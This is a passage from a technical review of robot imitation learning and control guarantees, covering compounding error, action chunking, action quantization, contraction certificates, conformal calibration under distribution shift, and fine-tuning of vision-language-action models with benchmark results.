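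With C = 2 and ρ = 0.8, the permitted error is 0.1r. Suppose the action error on the trajectory is 0.0005, the slope error there is 0.05, and curvature adds at most r². The condition becomes 0.0005 + 0.05r + r² ≤ 0.1r, which holds for r = 0.014, so the policy stays within 0.014 of the expert. If the slope error is 0.2, the condition fails for every r, however accurate the actions are. As with the fine-tuning margin, slope errors matter as much as action errors. The method needs the expert's derivatives, which a computer program can supply but a person steering a robot cannot.

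Noise can reveal the same information. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations but record the action the expert intended. In the two-plant example, the noise would push y away from zero, and the expert's response of −1.25y or 0.9375y would show the imitator what to copy. The noise enters through the same inputs as the policy's own errors, so it mostly pushes the system in the directions in which those errors grow.

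Zhang and colleagues prove that the total squared error is at most on the order of H/σ² times the squared action error on the training data, where σ is the size of the noise. The plant may be unstable by itself but must be stable under the expert, and the plant and both policies must be smooth. The proof also limits σ.

Half of the demonstrations in this theorem are noise-free, and they cover states that noisy demonstrations can miss. For example, in the plant xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ with many state variables, the expert u = −x reaches zero in one step. With noise, every state after the first equals the most recent noise vector, whose length in many dimensions is almost always close to its maximum. The noisy data therefore contain almost no states near zero, so a policy could match the expert on all of them and still be wrong where the expert comes to rest.

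In tests on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a single round of noisy data collection performed about as well as DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly runs the learned policy and asks the expert what it would have done in the states the policy reached. On HalfCheetah, performance improved with noise as large as about 0.4 per motor command, on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one severely hurt performance at that noise level. Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may be unsuitable for robots doing delicate work.

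### Executing actions in chunks

A chunked policy observes the state once, plans ℓ actions, and executes them all before observing it again. If the plant is stable by itself, this lack of feedback can help. In plant 1 above, z changes after an error and pulls y back. A chunked policy doesn't observe this change until the chunk ends, so it doesn't cancel it.

The general argument assumes that the policy plans each chunk as if it were controlling some imagined plant, and that this imagined loop is stable. Suppose two runs are a distance δ apart when a chunk begins. The plant alone would reduce this distance to at most C·ρˡ·δ. The two planned actions at step k differ by at most L·C·ρᵏ⁻¹·δ. Adding up their effects on the plant, the distance at the end of the chunk is at most

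(C·ρˡ + C²·L·ℓ·ρˡ⁻¹)·δ.

In the exponents, l is the chunk length ℓ. With C = 2, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, the factor is 5.6 for a chunk of 10 steps, 0.99 for 21 and 0.48 for 25, so chunks of at least 21 steps guarantee that the runs converge from one chunk to the next. The imagined plant need not resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the total squared error over a run of any length is at most a constant times the squared action error.

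One test of this used a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, with policies that predicted between 4 and 32 actions at a time. Executing more of the predicted actions before taking a new observation greatly increased the success rate, up to a point. Predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. The policies set the position of the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moved the joints to follow, which made the system the policies controlled stable. In HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, executing actions in chunks ruined performance.

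The theorem also requires the imagined loop to be stable, which ordinary training does not enforce. Chunking still helped in the experiments, so it is a sensible default for a large pretrained policy that acts through a good position controller. But the proof covers that case only if someone can show that the imagined loop is stable.

### Rounding actions to tokens

Many large robot policies turn continuous actions into tokens so that a Transformer can predict them like words. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse how this rounding affects compounding error. If the average rounding error is e, the number of demonstrations is n and the expert's actions are random, the expected loss is at most of the order of

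H/√n + H²·e,

apart from a factor for the size of the policy class. The result requires a plant whose response to action errors dies out exponentially. The policy must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense: in two nearby states, it must give nearly the same probability to every action.

A deterministic policy cannot meet this requirement, because any change in its action moves all the probability at once. For such policies, Cao and Xie therefore ignore small differences between actions and require uniform bins, which limit the rounding error everywhere. Suppose an action error of size r moves the plant's state by at most g·r. Their bound is then useful only if L·g is below 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the expert. This means the policy's response to a state error in any direction is too weak to reproduce it. The expert for plant 1 has L of at least 1.25, and an action error immediately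 moves that plant's state by the full size of the error, so L·g is above 1. The guarantee therefore excludes controllers that rely on strong feedback.

Rounding schemes learned from data can be much worse than bins. Cao and Xie construct an example with a stable plant, a deterministic Lipschitz expert, and a learned scheme whose average rounding error on the expert's data is tiny. When the policy runs with rounded actions, it loses a constant amount at every step, even with unlimited data. The scheme is accurate for the expert's usual actions but not for the actions the policy needs after a small deviation.

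Learning a model of the plant as well reduces the rounding term from H²·e to H·e, which matches a proven lower bound. The policy plans the whole run in the learned model and executes the actions without observing the real state. This is chunking with a single chunk as long as the run, so only the plant's own dynamics can remove disturbances.

Cao and Xie also respond to the exponential lower bound. On a stable plant, a policy that is smooth in their probabilistic sense has a loss over H steps of at most H times its total action error, up to a constant. If the policy adds normally distributed noise of size s, this constant grows as L/s, where L is the policy's slope, but the action error relative to a deterministic expert is at least about 0.8s per step. The noise size cancels, so the bound is of the order of L·H², while the largest possible loss is H. For long runs, the bound is therefore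 informative only if the policy's slope is very small or the expert itself acts randomly.

### Contractive diffusion policies

Diffusion policies performed comparatively well in the simulation of Simchowitz and colleagues, and contractive diffusion policies make the denoising steps less sensitive to errors. Denoising runs from random noise at t = 1 to an action at t = 0 and solves

da/dt = f(t)·a + h(t)·ε_θ(a, s, t).

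Here a is the partly denoised action, s is the robot's state, and ε_θ is a network that estimates the noise in a. The functions f and h come from the noise schedule. Errors in the network and in the numerical solution can build up over the denoising steps. The Jacobian of the right-hand side with respect to a is f(t)·I + h(t)·∂ε_θ/∂a, and training can change only ∂ε_θ/∂a.

Abyaneh and colleagues state that denoising contracts if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of ∂ε_θ/∂a is below −f/h. Their training loss penalizes large eigenvalues, which they estimate with three or four iterations instead of a full calculation. On the reinforcement learning benchmarks, training took 14% longer than with the method they built on.

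As printed, however, the condition has the wrong sign. It makes differences shrink as t increases, but denoising runs from t = 1 down to t = 0. For example, suppose f is zero and every demonstration in state s has the action 0. Denoising then takes every starting point to 0, which is perfect contraction. The correct noise estimate is a/σ, where σ is the noise level, and its slope is positive, but the printed condition requires a negative slope. Unless the code uses the opposite sign, the benefits in the experiments may come from general smoothing of the network.

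Those benefits varied by task. On 14 reinforcement learning datasets, the method averaged 65.7, compared with 61.2 for the method it extends, and it came first or tied for first on nine. Nearly a third of the gain came from a single kitchen task. On eight imitation tasks, the average success rates were as follows.

| Network type | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 0.64 | 0.78 |
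| U-Net | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The advantage was larger when the policies trained on only 10% of the data. Abyaneh and colleagues also ran each policy on a real Franka arm, 20 times on each of four tasks. The contractive policy solved three of the four tasks and often did better than the same method without the penalty, especially on the two tasks that needed the most precision.

None of this proves that the robot's trajectories converge, because denoising can contract perfectly to the actions of a policy that makes the plant unstable. Less random variation could even remove an advantage, because if every seed leads to the same action and that action varies smoothly with the state, the policy is one of the simple policies that the exponential lower bound covers. Abyaneh and colleagues leave to future work how strongly the denoising network responds to changes in the robot's state.

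## The premises of a guarantee and how distribution shift breaks them

The bounds on imitation error hold only under conditions on the plant, the data and the policy, and so does every certificate described so far. For a contraction certificate, the argument runs as follows. Suppose that:

- the state stays in the certified region;
- the model's error in the plant's velocity never exceeds a known bound d;
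- the policy's observation determines the state;
- the dynamics are smooth;
- the actuators deliver the action that the policy commands.

Then the state ends up within overshoot factor × d / λ of its reference. A statistical certificate also requires new runs to resemble the runs it was based on, and the result is useful only if the task requires convergence. When one of these premises fails, the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still work.

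### The certified region and the size of the tube

C3M keeps the metric's eigenvalues roughly between 0.1 and 10, and CARL's target contraction rate is 0.5. The overshoot factor is then √(10/0.1) = 10, so for a disturbance of at most 0.05, the guarantee allows an error of up to 10 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 1.0. For an angle in radians, that is 57 degrees. The certified region for Harapanahalli and colleagues' drone allowed only 0.39 radians of roll and pitch, so an error bound this large would not fit inside it.

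The tube must also allow for the starting error. A robot that starts 0.2 from its reference has an error bound that begins at 2.0 and falls towards 1.0. Learning errors widen the tube further. Suppose one unit of action changes the plant's velocity by one unit, and the learned action is wrong by 0.01 plus 0.02 times the distance from the reference. In the bound of Tsukamoto and colleagues, the proportional part lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.3 and the constant part adds 0.01 to the disturbance, so the radius becomes 10 × 0.06 / 0.3 = 2.0. Their bound on the learning error holds only on a bounded set of states, so the tube must also fit inside that set.

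When the tube doesn't fit inside the region, the state may still settle or may grow without limit, as a one-state example shows. In the closed loop dx/dt = −x + x³ + d, d is a constant push and the state starts at zero. The loop contracts at rate 0.25 where |x| is at most 0.5, so the tube has radius 4d and fits inside that region for pushes up to 0.125. The state itself stays inside for pushes up to 0.375. Between 0.375 and about 0.385 it leaves the region but still settles, and beyond that it grows without limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to pushes between 0.125 and about 0.385, even though the state stays bounded. Harapanahalli and colleagues' drone also left its region on some runs and returned.

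The usual remedy is to plan reference trajectories that keep the whole tube inside the region. Sharma and colleagues make this easier by training the policy and metric to minimise the tube's size. If the tube is still wider than the region, no reference trajectory can keep it inside.

### Errors in the model

For the plant dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = −3x, suppose a worn motor delivers only 30% of its modelled effect. The loop becomes dx/dt = x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which diverges. The model error is 2.1|x|, so no constant d bounds it over all states. On the region where |x| is at most 1, the bound is 2.1, which gives a tube of radius 1.05. This is slightly too wide for the region, so the method correctly gives no guarantee. If an engineer assumed a smaller d, the tube could fit and the method would give a false guarantee.

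Adaptive control can estimate unknown parameters while the robot runs, but its proofs typically assume that these parameters enter the equations linearly. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) instead uses conformal prediction, which turns the errors in past runs into a bound on the error in the next one. An engineer runs the robot n times and records the largest model error that remains in each run after a learned correction. For a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest.

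The method requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, as long as n is at least k.

Wei and colleagues replaced d in the tube formula with this bound. They tested it on a simulated three-state plant whose model had wrong parameters and overstated some of the inputs' effects by a factor of two. A network learned to predict the model error from 1,260 runs, and the controller cancelled as much of the predicted error as its inputs could reach. After calibration on 540 more runs, the state stayed in the tube in 96.7% of 245 test runs, against a target of 95%. Without the correction, most runs left the tube. On a simulated aircraft, all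 ten test runs stayed in the tube, but ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

### Observations that do not determine the state

If a policy controls a mass on a frictionless track and sees its position but not its velocity, the mass never settles. Any force that depends only on position acts like a spring, so the total energy stays constant. Training cannot fix this unless the policy gets the velocity or a memory of past positions.

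A sensor error can be much less serious. If a camera has moved by b, the policy u = −3x becomes u = −3(x + b), and the scalar plant follows dx/dt = −2x − 3b. This loop still contracts at rate 2, but every trajectory converges to −1.5b instead of zero. If the camera instead measures distances at less than a third of their true size, the policy's corrections are too weak and the plant diverges.

Control engineers usually estimate the state with an observer and treat the estimation error as a disturbance. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds this error by conformal prediction, using the largest error in each run as the score. This requires the true state during calibration, for example from a motion capture system. The calibration runs must also come from the same closed loop as later runs, because a policy that moves the system faster may make the state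 harder to estimate. For a policy that works from camera images of an open-ended scene, it may be unclear which variables the state should contain.

### Contact with the ground

Suppose two identical feet fall at 1 metre per second, one of them a millimetre higher than the other. The lower foot lands and stops a millisecond earlier, and in that time the two velocities differ by 1 metre per second. Starting the feet a micrometre apart shortens the interval to a microsecond, but the velocities still differ by 1 metre per second. No fixed overshoot factor times the starting distance can bound that difference, so a robot that walks well can fail to contract in the usual sense.

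Researchers handle this by comparing trajectories before and after each impact. A saltation matrix converts a small displacement just before an impact into the displacement just after it, including the effect of landing slightly early or late. Zhu, Ologan and colleagues (2026), in *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types*, multiply these matrices with those for the smooth phases in between. The largest singular value of the product, χ, is the largest factor by which the planned motion can scale a small displacement. If χ is below 1, all small displacements shrink by the end, although they may grow along the way.

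They computed χ for a simulated four-legged robot under a classical linear-quadratic controller. The best predictor of convergence was the duty factor, the fraction of the gait cycle that each foot spends on the ground. Its standardized effect on χ was −0.68, compared with 0.26 for speed. At the same duty factor, walking and trotting did not differ significantly.

For gaits trained with PPO, Zhu and colleagues measured success rates instead of χ. In simulation, with the feet 0.15 metres apart and random pushes, a trot with a duty factor of 0.5 crossed a beam in 31.8% of trials, while walks with duty factors of 0.8 or more succeeded in over 70%. They also tested a real robot with a model predictive controller on a beam 0.15 metres wide. It crossed in 12 of 15 trials with a duty factor of 0.5 and in all 30 trials with 0.75. If the duty factor made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance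 of all three falls happening at 0.5. The robot relied on carefully calibrated motion capture for its position, which may have helped at either duty factor.

*Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) describes another standard tool, the Poincaré return map, which gives the state just after one footfall as a function of the state just after the previous one. If every eigenvalue of the map's linearization has magnitude less than 1, the gait is locally stable.

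Both tools cover only small displacements around one motion. If a foot catches on a step, the order of contacts changes and the calculation no longer describes the motion. Impacts also magnify errors in the model. According to *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026), a study of a one-legged hopping drone, tiny errors in the robot's mass or the bounciness of its contact lead to large differences after landing. The drone's developers therefore trained a policy by reinforcement learning without inverting the impact model. This may produce robust behaviour, but it doesn't supply a bound.

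### Limits of the actuators

Suppose the scalar plant's motor can deliver an action of at most 1 in either direction. With u = −3x, it reaches this limit when |x| is 1/3. Contraction fails beyond that point, because the action is constant and no longer pulls neighbouring trajectories together, so they separate at rate 1. The state still returns to zero as long as |x| is below 1. Above 1, the motor is too weak and the state diverges.

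Sharma and colleagues and Wei and colleagues handle this by reserving part of the actuator's range for feedback. If the tube has radius 0.1, the feedback may need an action of up to 0.3, so a planner can use at most 0.7 for the reference. The certificate still holds, but the robot has less force available for its task. Reserving range does not help with a motor that responds late, so the engineer has to add the motor's own dynamics to the model, as Harapanahalli and colleagues did by making thrust a state variable. Each added variable makes verification harder.

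### Changing the policy after calibration

Fine-tuning breaks exchangeability because the new policy's runs come from a different distribution than the calibration runs. For example, suppose the plant is xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where the disturbances wₜ are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the score is |x| at the end of a long run. Under the policy u = −0.7x, calibration with many runs and α = 0.05 gives a bound of about 2.26, which should hold in 95% of runs. If fine-tuning changes the policy to u = −0.3x, only 68% of runs end within that bound. The loop is still stable, contracting by a factor of 0.9 per step, but the 95% probability is no longer correct.

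The bounds of Wei and colleagues and the statistical bound for CARL from Cho and colleagues depend on exchangeability in the same way. Wei and colleagues point out that even tightening a planner's limits can break exchangeability, because the robot then follows different trajectories. They suggest splitting the calibration data, using one part to size the tube and the other to recalibrate.

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) and *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) both recommend recalibrating on fresh data when the policy or agent changes. This is easy in a simulator. On a real machine, the engineer has to run the policy before it has a guarantee, at least 19 times for a failure probability of 5% and at least 999 times for 0.1%.

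Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, carry a guarantee over to the next policy before it runs. In their main example, a car plans around a pedestrian who reacts to it. The score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. After each round of runs, they set the new safety radius to

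latest conformal bound + β × (change in the car's policy),

where β limits how far a change in the car's actions can move the pedestrian. The new policy depends on the new radius, so they solve for both together. If the old radius is r and the latest bound q is smaller, a simple rule gives (q + κr)/(1 + κ), where κ is β times the policy's sensitivity to the radius. In a second test, with drones, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

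In the car simulation, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted tube at the target rate of 90% with this method. When the planner recalibrated after every round but ignored the effect of its next update, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy had almost stopped changing. Coverage also fell to nearly zero when the planner calibrated only once, at the start.

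In the drone test, by contrast, one drone flew among five others and never collided under any of the calibration rules, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour hardly depended on the update. The radius settled at about 1 metre, although the proof that it converges requires κ below 1/3.

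The method needs a bound on how much the policy changes, and the policies it considers are planned action sequences or depend on a single radius. For a fine-tuned network, the change must stay bounded at every state the robot may reach, which again raises the problem of states without data.

An engineer can also limit how far the new policy departs from one known to be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this by capping the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the safe policy's. PPO clips the same ratio, but here the system enforces the cap by rejecting some sampled actions. Runs of the safe policy determine how high the cap can be for a chosen level of risk. Prinster and colleagues warn against simply choosing the most ambitious policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable, because that favours policies whose risk was underestimated.

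The method was tested on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, and it assumes that the environment itself does not change. In its basic setting, the policy also doesn't affect the distribution of situations, whereas a robot's policy largely determines which states it meets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee bounds only the average risk. That average can be 5% when nineteen deployments never violate the limit and a twentieth always does. The paper proposes a bound that holds for a given deployment with high probability, but only as the sample size tends to infinity.

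### Shift in the plant, the observations and the requested trajectory

Distribution shift affects a contraction certificate differently depending on what has changed.

| What shifts | Example | When the certificate still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | A heavier load or stronger wind | The model error stays within d, and the tube fits in the certified region |
| The observations | A moved camera or a reworded instruction | A separate proof bounds the resulting error in the action |
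| The requested trajectory | A new route | The plant can follow the route, and the whole tube stays in the certified region |

Contraction handles new trajectories best, because one proof covers every reference trajectory that meets its conditions. The proof also covers changes to the plant, up to a limit the engineer chose in advance. It usually does not cover changes to the observations at all.

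A learned policy can fail much more often when only the wording of its instruction changes. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. On one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded in 85.6% of runs with the instruction from its training and in 47.6% with a paraphrase, although the robot and the scenes were the same. One of the researchers later judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, but the success rate fell by a similar amount for the rest. Further fine-tuning on paraphrased instructions removed the loss, which a certificate for the arm would not have covered.

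The policy's confidence is a weak sign of such a shift. In another test, Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA the training instruction and three paraphrases at every step, and executed the action that the model rated most probable. That action came from the training instruction in 37% of steps, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Instead of trying to detect a shift after it has happened, a controller can avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar states. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, proposed an early method for this. A density model estimates how common a state s and action a were in the training data, written P(s, a). A familiar action can still lead somewhere unfamiliar, so they define

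G(s₀, a₀) = min over future actions of max over t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ).

G is the density at the least familiar point the robot will have to pass through, even if it stays as close to the data as it can. Suppose one action has density 0.5 now but leads to states where no action has density above 0.01, while another has density 0.2 now and lets the robot stay at 0.2 forever. A density threshold of 0.1 permits both actions, but the same threshold applied to G permits only the second. If G is exact, a robot that keeps to this limit can always stay within familiar states and actions.

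A learned G is only approximate, and training it usually involves a discount factor γ, which weakens the guarantee over time. Even without other errors, a threshold of c guarantees a density of only c to the power γ⁻ᵗ after t steps. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.002 after 100 steps. A stricter threshold is safer but can prevent the robot from doing its task. In a simulated hopping task, the robot fell with a loose threshold, reached its goal with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one.

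The method depends heavily on the data. Kang and colleagues tested it on an unstable plant. When the data came from random actions, they found only a small region near rest where the robot could remain among common states and actions. The region was much larger when the data came from a noisy stabilizing controller. G depends on the plant and the data but not on the policy, so an engineer can keep using it after fine-tuning as long as the new policy's actions obey the limit. G doesn't guarantee that the policy is accurate in familiar states or that the closed loop contracts.

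### Tasks with more than one goal

Contraction removes the effect of the starting state, but some tasks depend on it. Suppose a robot has to carry an object to the nearer of two bins, at x = 1 and x = −1. One closed loop that does this is

dx/dt = x − x³.

The system ẋ = x − x³ has resting points at −1, 0 and 1. The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is −2 at the two bins (−1 and 1) and +1 at the midpoint (0), so both bins are stable and the midpoint is unstable. Trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up 2 apart, 100 times their initial distance.

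No metric makes this loop contract, because contraction requires the distance between any two robots to shrink to zero, and a robot resting at 1 stays 2 away from one resting at −1. By the same argument, no closed loop whose equation does not change with time can both contract and have two stable goals. Nor can such a loop contract if it produces a walking gait that keeps its own rhythm, because two robots half a cycle apart would stay half a cycle apart. The loop can still contract around each goal separately. For example, the system above contracts at a rate of about 0.69 in the region from 0.75 upwards, and never leaves that region once inside it.

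The standard reply is to let a planner choose the goal. In the methods of Tsukamoto et al. and Sharma et al., the policy only has to follow a reference trajectory supplied from outside. With a reference r, the loop dx/dt = −2(x − r) contracts at rate 2 whether r is 1 or −1, so one certificate covers trips to both bins.

This certificate does not cover the planner. If the planner keeps setting r to the nearer bin, the planner and policy together again have two stable goals, and two robots on opposite sides of the midpoint move apart. Near the midpoint, sensor noise can make the planner switch back and forth, so that the robot hovers between the bins while following every reference correctly. A planner that commits to its first choice avoids this switching, and the guarantee then applies to the rest of the trip, but it does not show that the planner chose the right bin. When a single network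 both chooses the goal and moves the arm, there may be no separate reference trajectory for a certificate to use.

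## Fine-tuned robot foundation models and language-model agents

Vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA are often networks of this kind. Developers usually start from a vision-language model pretrained on images and text, train it on robot recordings, and then fine-tune it for a particular robot or task.

### Current models and how developers fine-tune them

Robot foundation models vary widely in size. The open model Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has 4.7 billion parameters, according to Sing Tao Headline's *小米開源首代機器人VLA模型 已實現物理智能泛化* (2026). OpenVLA-OFT, a common choice in research, has 7 billion. Koetsier (2026) reports on a model with 50 billion in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*.

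The models output actions as tokens or as continuous numbers. OpenVLA divides the range of each action dimension into bins and predicts one token per dimension. Flow-based models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 turn random noise into a chunk of future actions in several steps (*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, 2026). Wall-OSS-0.5 (X Square Robot, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its pretrained part learns by predicting tokens, and a flow-based part generates the movements that the robot executes.

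The repeated steps of a flow-based model take time. *MambaAct* (2026) reduces this time by 58.8% on a real robot, mainly by making the part that generates actions ten times smaller. Xiaomi's model computes the next actions while the robot is still carrying out earlier ones.

Most fine-tuning uses demonstrations and behaviour cloning. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often have fewer than 100 demonstrations or a few hours of data. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2 adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) also describes training on human corrections, which, unlike ordinary demonstrations, provide data from states the policy itself reaches.

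Reinforcement learning needs no new demonstrations. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions from the better attempts more likely.

### What a contraction proof would need

Let h(x) be the camera image in state x, and ℓ the instruction. The closed loop is dx/dt = f(x, π_θ(h(x), ℓ)), and its Jacobian is

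J = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·(∂π_θ/∂h)·(∂h/∂x).

The last factor describes how the image changes when the robot or an object moves. There is no formula for it in a real kitchen. A simulator can approximate it, but pixel values jump where one object passes in front of another.

| What the proof needs | Situation for a vision-language-action model |
|---|---|
| The state x | Sensors measure the joints, but usually not the weight, friction and exact position of every object |
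| The plant model f | Good for an arm in free space, poor for contact and soft objects |
| The policy's slope, ∂π_θ/∂h | Software can compute it at one image, but no useful bound covers a whole region |
| The image's slope, ∂h/∂x | Approximate, and only in a simulator |
| A certified region | No practical description covers all the images that can occur |

Checking the condition over a box of images instead of a box of states would not solve the problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the largest system with a verified contraction metric has only ten state variables. The policy would also have to satisfy the condition on every image in the box, and almost all of them would be pixel noise that no camera would record.

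The instruction stays fixed during a run, so each instruction produces its own closed loop and needs its own proof. Words are discrete, so a proof for one wording does not extend by continuity to a similar one. Action chunks and delays add to the state. If 20 actions of seven numbers each are waiting to run, the state must include those 140 numbers.

### Success under changed conditions

Since proofs are unavailable, developers rely on benchmarks. LIBERO is a simulator with 130 tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats four groups of these tasks with changes to the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of instructions, lighting, background, sensor noise or object layout. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, and each policy trains only on standard LIBERO demonstrations before attempting every variant once.

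The table gives success rates in percent. MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), describes movements in a local frame that depends on the observation. *ΔWAM* (2026) combines a policy with a learned model of how the scene changes.

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
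| MCF-Proto | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 98.3 | 82.1 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

ΔWAM succeeded in 98.2% of the unchanged tasks, so a moved camera or a new layout still lowers its success rate by almost 40 percentage points. Averages can hide such weaknesses. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost at most 1.6 points to changes in lighting, background or sensor noise, but its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

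Contraction most directly addresses the change in starting pose. If the closed loop contracted over a region containing both the old and the new pose, the arm would return to the motion that works. OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9% success rate suggests that its loop does not contract over such a region, or contracts too slowly to finish the task in time. ΔWAM's 96.2% is much better, but it does not show that trajectories converge, because an arm can complete a task in many ways.

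A related benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, tests whether policies have only memorised their training tasks. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed its design and shifted positions by 0.05 along both horizontal axes. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 84.7% to 24%.

Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested fine-tuned policies on new instructions in familiar scenes. An ordinarily fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of its training tasks but only about a quarter of the tasks with new instructions. Zhang and Bisk call this failure "instruction blindness": a policy trained to pick up the cream cheese in one scene may still do so when told to pick up the butter.

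### Remedies for forgetting and overfitting

Fine-tuning can also destroy earlier skills. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations from a sequence of LIBERO tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 78.7 percentage points. Success on tasks outside the sequence fell from 51.5% to 1.1%.

The simplest remedy is to average the old and new weights. Yadav and colleagues use

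θ = (1 − α)·θ_old + α·θ_new,

and choose α by testing a few values between 0 and 1. They fine-tuned a policy for a real Franka arm on 50 to 100 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or putting plates in a rack. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or camera views, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 30 to 50% of runs on average. Merged policies exceeded 60% on the plates and came close to 80% on the whiteboard. They also performed as well as the old policy on 44 other tasks. In simulation, merging only the language-model part worked about as well as merging everything. Yadav and colleagues do not fully understand why the method works.

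These results are success rates, and averaging weights can turn two stable controllers into an unstable one. For example, a policy for the plant dx/dt = x + u might compute u = a·b·x. The weights (a, b) = (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give u = −3x, so the loop contracts at rate 2. Their average, (1, 1), gives u = x, so the state diverges at rate 2. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than this, so the risk is probably small, but the method doesn't rule it out.

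*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts how far each part of the network moves from its pretrained weights. The restriction is strongest in the first vision layers and decreases linearly to zero in the last language layers. It acts only when the task gradient points back towards the pretrained weights, and then it undoes some or all of any increase in distance, depending on its strength. For example, if a step takes a layer from distance 1.00 to 1.05, a strength of 1 returns it to 1.00 and a strength of 0.5 returns it to 1.025.

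On a real Franka arm, MAPS raised success with changed objects from 22.5% to 52.5%, with 40 runs per method. In one simulated benchmark, it raised success under shift from 8.9% to 35.8%, but freezing one of the two vision encoders alone gave 33.6%. On groups of LIBERO tasks left out of training, average success with MAPS never exceeded 7%. Staying near the old weights does not bound the robot's trajectory, because a small weight change can greatly alter the policy's slope, as in the sine-wave example.

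Zhang and Bisk look for flat minima, where small weight changes hardly affect the loss. They use sharpness-aware minimization, which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation. Average success rose from 13.8% to 36.3% on a real arm given new instructions in familiar scenes.

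In simulation, much of the improvement from sharpness-aware minimization seems to come from its lower learning rate. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 13.7 to 28.7 percentage points across three benchmarks, but its average gains over fine-tuning at the same low learning rate were only 6.6, 2.3 and 2.9 points.

Flatness is indirectly linked to the policy's slope. If the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, the output's slope with respect to x is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times its slope with respect to W. A policy that is insensitive to small changes in W is therefore also insensitive to small changes in the image, but only at images where its sensitivity to W was checked. As with a Lipschitz cap, low sensitivity alone does not make the closed loop stable. Zhang and Bisk measured task success and sharpness, neither of which bounds the closed loop's trajectories.

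Niu and colleagues use the fact that most tasks tolerate small differences in action. If the best movement is 1 centimetre to the left, 0.9 or 1.1 centimetres may work just as well. They define the feasible action neighbourhood as the actions around the best one whose expected long-run reward is within δ of that action's. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few demonstrations tends to put nearly all probability on the recorded action, so they add a penalty that pulls the action distribution towards a normal distribution centred on the policy's own most probable action.

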